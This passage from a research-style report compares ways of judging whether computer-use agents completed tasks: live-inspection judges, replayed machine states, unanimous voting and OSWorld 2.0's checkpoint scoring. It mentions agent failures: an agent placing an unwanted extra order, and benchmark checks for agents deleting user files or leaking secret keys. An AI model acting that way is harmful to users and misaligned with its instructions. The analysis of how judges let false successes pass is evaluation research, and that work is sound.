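VAGEN made about half as many errors of each kind as the judge that used only the recording. Some of this improvement might come from better use of the screenshots, so Cui and colleagues also ran VAGEN without its tools for inspecting the machine. Its accuracy, measured against OSWorld's scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, almost the same as FullTrajEval's 78.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from live inspection. Removing the mouse and keyboard lowered accuracy to 79.4%, while removing shell and Python lowered it only to 82.0%.

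VAGEN's accuracy is about ten points higher when measured against human labels than against the scripts' verdicts, because the scripts rejected many successful runs. Cui and colleagues checked every run the scripts had accepted and found no false successes. Two annotators then examined the rejected runs. One found 37 false failures and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Counting those 34 as successes raises the agent's success rate from 55.9% to about 65%.

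Three of their examples show how this happens:

- An agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of through the menus, and the script didn't recognise the result.
- An agent had to identify the mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
- An agent had to add a column to a table in columns A and B. It put the new column in D, and the script checked only C.

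The first two verdicts look clearly wrong. The third is debatable, because a user would probably expect the new column next to the others.

Better verdicts also improved training. Cui and colleagues trained the same agent on about 6,000 tasks with different judges supplying the rewards. As measured by the scripts, its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 30.5% with ProRe and to 34.3% with VAGEN.

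A live judge can catch most of the errors that screenshots can't confirm or rule out. It can read the saved file, open the Sent folder or count the orders in a customer's account. It helps less when the agent gives a correct answer in an unexpected format, because the answer is already in the recording and the judge only has to interpret it sensibly.

### The same models with and without access

*AJ-Bench* tests how much access to the environment helps a given model. It has 516 runs in total, of which 104 are OSWorld runs on slides, documents and spreadsheets, with labels that people checked. Combining the published rates for the three kinds of file gives these results:

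| Judge's model | Access to the live machine | Failed runs accepted | Good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 16% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 26% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 18% | 20% |

Access reduced both kinds of error and roughly halved the share of good runs that each model rejected. This makes sense for office files, where a judge without access may reject a run because it can't confirm the result. But the comparison may overstate the advantage over screenshot judges, because DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't process images and had to rely on text when it lacked access. The sample is also small, with about 52 successes and 52 failures.

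Both models still made many mistakes even with access to the machine. In about two thirds of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on office files, it inspected something but misread the result. Skipping a necessary check accounted for around a fifth of its errors on slides and spreadsheets, but almost none of its errors on text documents.

A judge can have correct evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In a file-management task from another part of *AJ-Bench*, the user wanted all files with duplicate content moved to a folder called "duplicates". The agent left one copy of each file where it was. The judge compared the files and found the remaining copies. It considered whether the task required moving every copy, but called the agent's interpretation "defensible" and accepted the run. The official script requires every copy to move. More access to the computer would not have changed this verdict,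 because the judge already knew where all the files were.

### When inspection changes the evidence

The Do Not Disturb case also shows the danger of live inspection. To see the switch, VAGEN opened the same panel the agent had used. An accidental click would have turned the setting on, and VAGEN could then have accepted a failed run. A shell command that only reads the setting avoids this risk.

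Several of the errors in earlier sections could come from the judge itself:

- If the judge closes a document to reopen it, the program may ask whether to save. Choosing Save writes the agent's unsaved edit to the file, and choosing not to save discards it.
- If the judge reloads a page just after a purchase, the browser may offer to send the form again, which could create a second order.
- If the judge opens an unread email and so marks it as read, a later comparison of the database will include a change that the agent didn't make.

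A judge can avoid most of these problems by checking in the right order. It should copy the files and databases before it touches any window, examine the copies, and only then open the programs. If a virtual machine is available, the judge can also take a snapshot first and do its checks on a restored copy.

Cui and colleagues tested a read-only rule for the judge. The prompt forbade the judge to create files, change settings or buy anything, and a second model helped to enforce this. The rule let them run the judge several times on one machine and take a majority vote. The judge was only slightly less accurate without the rule, which suggests that the judge seldom damaged the evidence. But a prompt can't block a forbidden click. Cui and colleagues recommend a sandbox with limited permissions, which would be safer for any judge with a command line.

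### When the machine is gone

Benchmarks often delete the virtual machine when a run ends, and old recordings usually come without one. *AJ-Bench* rebuilds the final state by starting a new machine and repeating the agent's recorded actions. This works only if the programs behave the same way each time, so *AJ-Bench* excludes tasks with unstable windows, such as unpredictable pop-ups. A slower launch or an extra dialog could leave the copy in a different state from the original, and the judge would then evaluate the wrong run.

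Replaying is also unsuitable for tasks on live services, because repeating a purchase would place another order and repeating an email task would send another message. For these tasks, the judge can use only what the benchmark recorded during the run, so it helps to save the final files, the database and the browser's requests along with the screenshots. Snapshots of the whole machine preserve more, but Cui and colleagues found them slow to restore and expensive to store.

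### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

Disagreement among three judges of the same run can be useful. The voting rule in *CUARewardBench* accepts a run only if all the judges accept it and rejects it only if all reject it. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

The best version uses GLM-4.5V-106B twice, once with the simpler prompt and once with the stricter one, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the stricter prompt. The two prompts lean towards opposite errors, so a verdict that survives both is more reliable. The published rates imply these results on the benchmark's 272 runs:

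| | Majority vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 81.6% | 89.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| Failed runs accepted | 27 | 9 |
| Good runs rejected | 19 | 6 |
| Runs without a verdict | 0 | 94 |

Requiring a unanimous vote avoids 31 of the majority vote's 46 errors, but it leaves 94 runs, more than a third of the total, without a verdict. The majority vote would have judged 63 of those correctly.

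The Youtu-Agent Team considers this a good trade-off for training, but it didn't train an agent with the rule and warns that the rule might discard valuable examples. The undecided runs probably include many that are hard to judge, so an agent trained on the rest might get less practice at those tasks.

The rule is much less suitable for measuring success rates. In this test it accepted 88 runs, or 32%. Counting all the undecided runs as successes would raise the figure to 67%. The true rate was 51%, which could not be worked out from the votes.

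Requiring a unanimous vote reduces errors that only some judges make, such as misreading a button or confused reasoning. It doesn't help when all the judges lack the same evidence, such as whether a document that looks right was saved. The vote would then make a false success look especially reliable.

### Scripts for most of the score

XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 uses both scripts and a model judge for scoring. It has 108 long tasks, many involving several programs. In one, the agent must claim expenses using receipts, emails, a bank account and an internal reimbursement system. Mengqi Yuan, one of the benchmark's developers, explained the scoring in a talk reported in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

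Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, weighted by importance and difficulty. For example, finding the information on which the whole claim depends might earn much more than entering a name correctly. A model judge scores the parts that are too open-ended for a script, but the developers keep its share of the scoring below 50% because they found it unreliable, especially for visual information.

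The benchmark hosts its own copies of 31 websites, which keeps the sites from changing between runs. Some checkpoints test safety, so an agent loses points if it deletes the user's files while completing the task or publishes a secret key along with code.

All the checks apply to the final state of the machine, so an agent that prepares a claim but never submits it should lose the relevant points if a checkpoint tests for the submitted claim. But the benchmark doesn't check intermediate steps, so it can miss a harmful action that the agent later reversed. The grader in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) reads both the database and a log of changes. This makes it well suited to detecting failures like one in that paper, where the agent placed the right order and then went on to place an unwanted one.

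OSWorld 2.0 reports both a partial score and the share of tasks completed in full. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of the tasks. Epoch AI uses the full-completion figure, which counts a task only if every checkpoint passes. This stricter rule makes false successes less likely, because an agent that misses a step passes only if the checkpoint for that step is faulty or absent.

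Requiring every checkpoint to pass also makes false failures more likely. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect run would then have a 0.99²⁷, or about 76%, chance of passing them all. A strict format check or an overlooked alternative solution therefore does more harm in a long task than in a short one. The partial score is much less sensitive to a single faulty checkpoint, but it can stay high when the last step is missing, as in WindowsWorld.

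### Cost and access

The designs differ greatly in what they need, and the published costs are in different units.

| Design | What it needs | Published or implied cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | All screenshots, the actions and the final answer | 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots |
| VAGEN | The recording and the machine as the agent left it | On average 17 steps, 12 images and 1,200 tokens of output per run |
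| Unanimous vote | The recording | Three judgments per run, and no verdict on about a third of runs |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Its own websites, scripts for each task and a model | About 2,900 checkpoints for people to design and maintain |

Most of the Universal Verifier's calls rate one screenshot each, so they can run in parallel, and a smaller model can handle them. Despite its extra tools, VAGEN used slightly fewer images than a judge given the last 15 screenshots, though that judge produced about a third less output. VAGEN's main additional expense is keeping a machine running for each verdict, which could be considerable when an agent in training produces thousands of runs.

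A developer could inspect fewer machines by starting with a vote on the recordings and using live inspection only for the undecided runs. In the test of unanimous voting, this would have meant inspecting 94 machines instead of 272. But the developer would have to keep all the machines until the vote was finished, and runs that left documents unsaved could still pass unanimously. Tasks whose result doesn't appear on the screen should therefore go straight to a script or a live judge.
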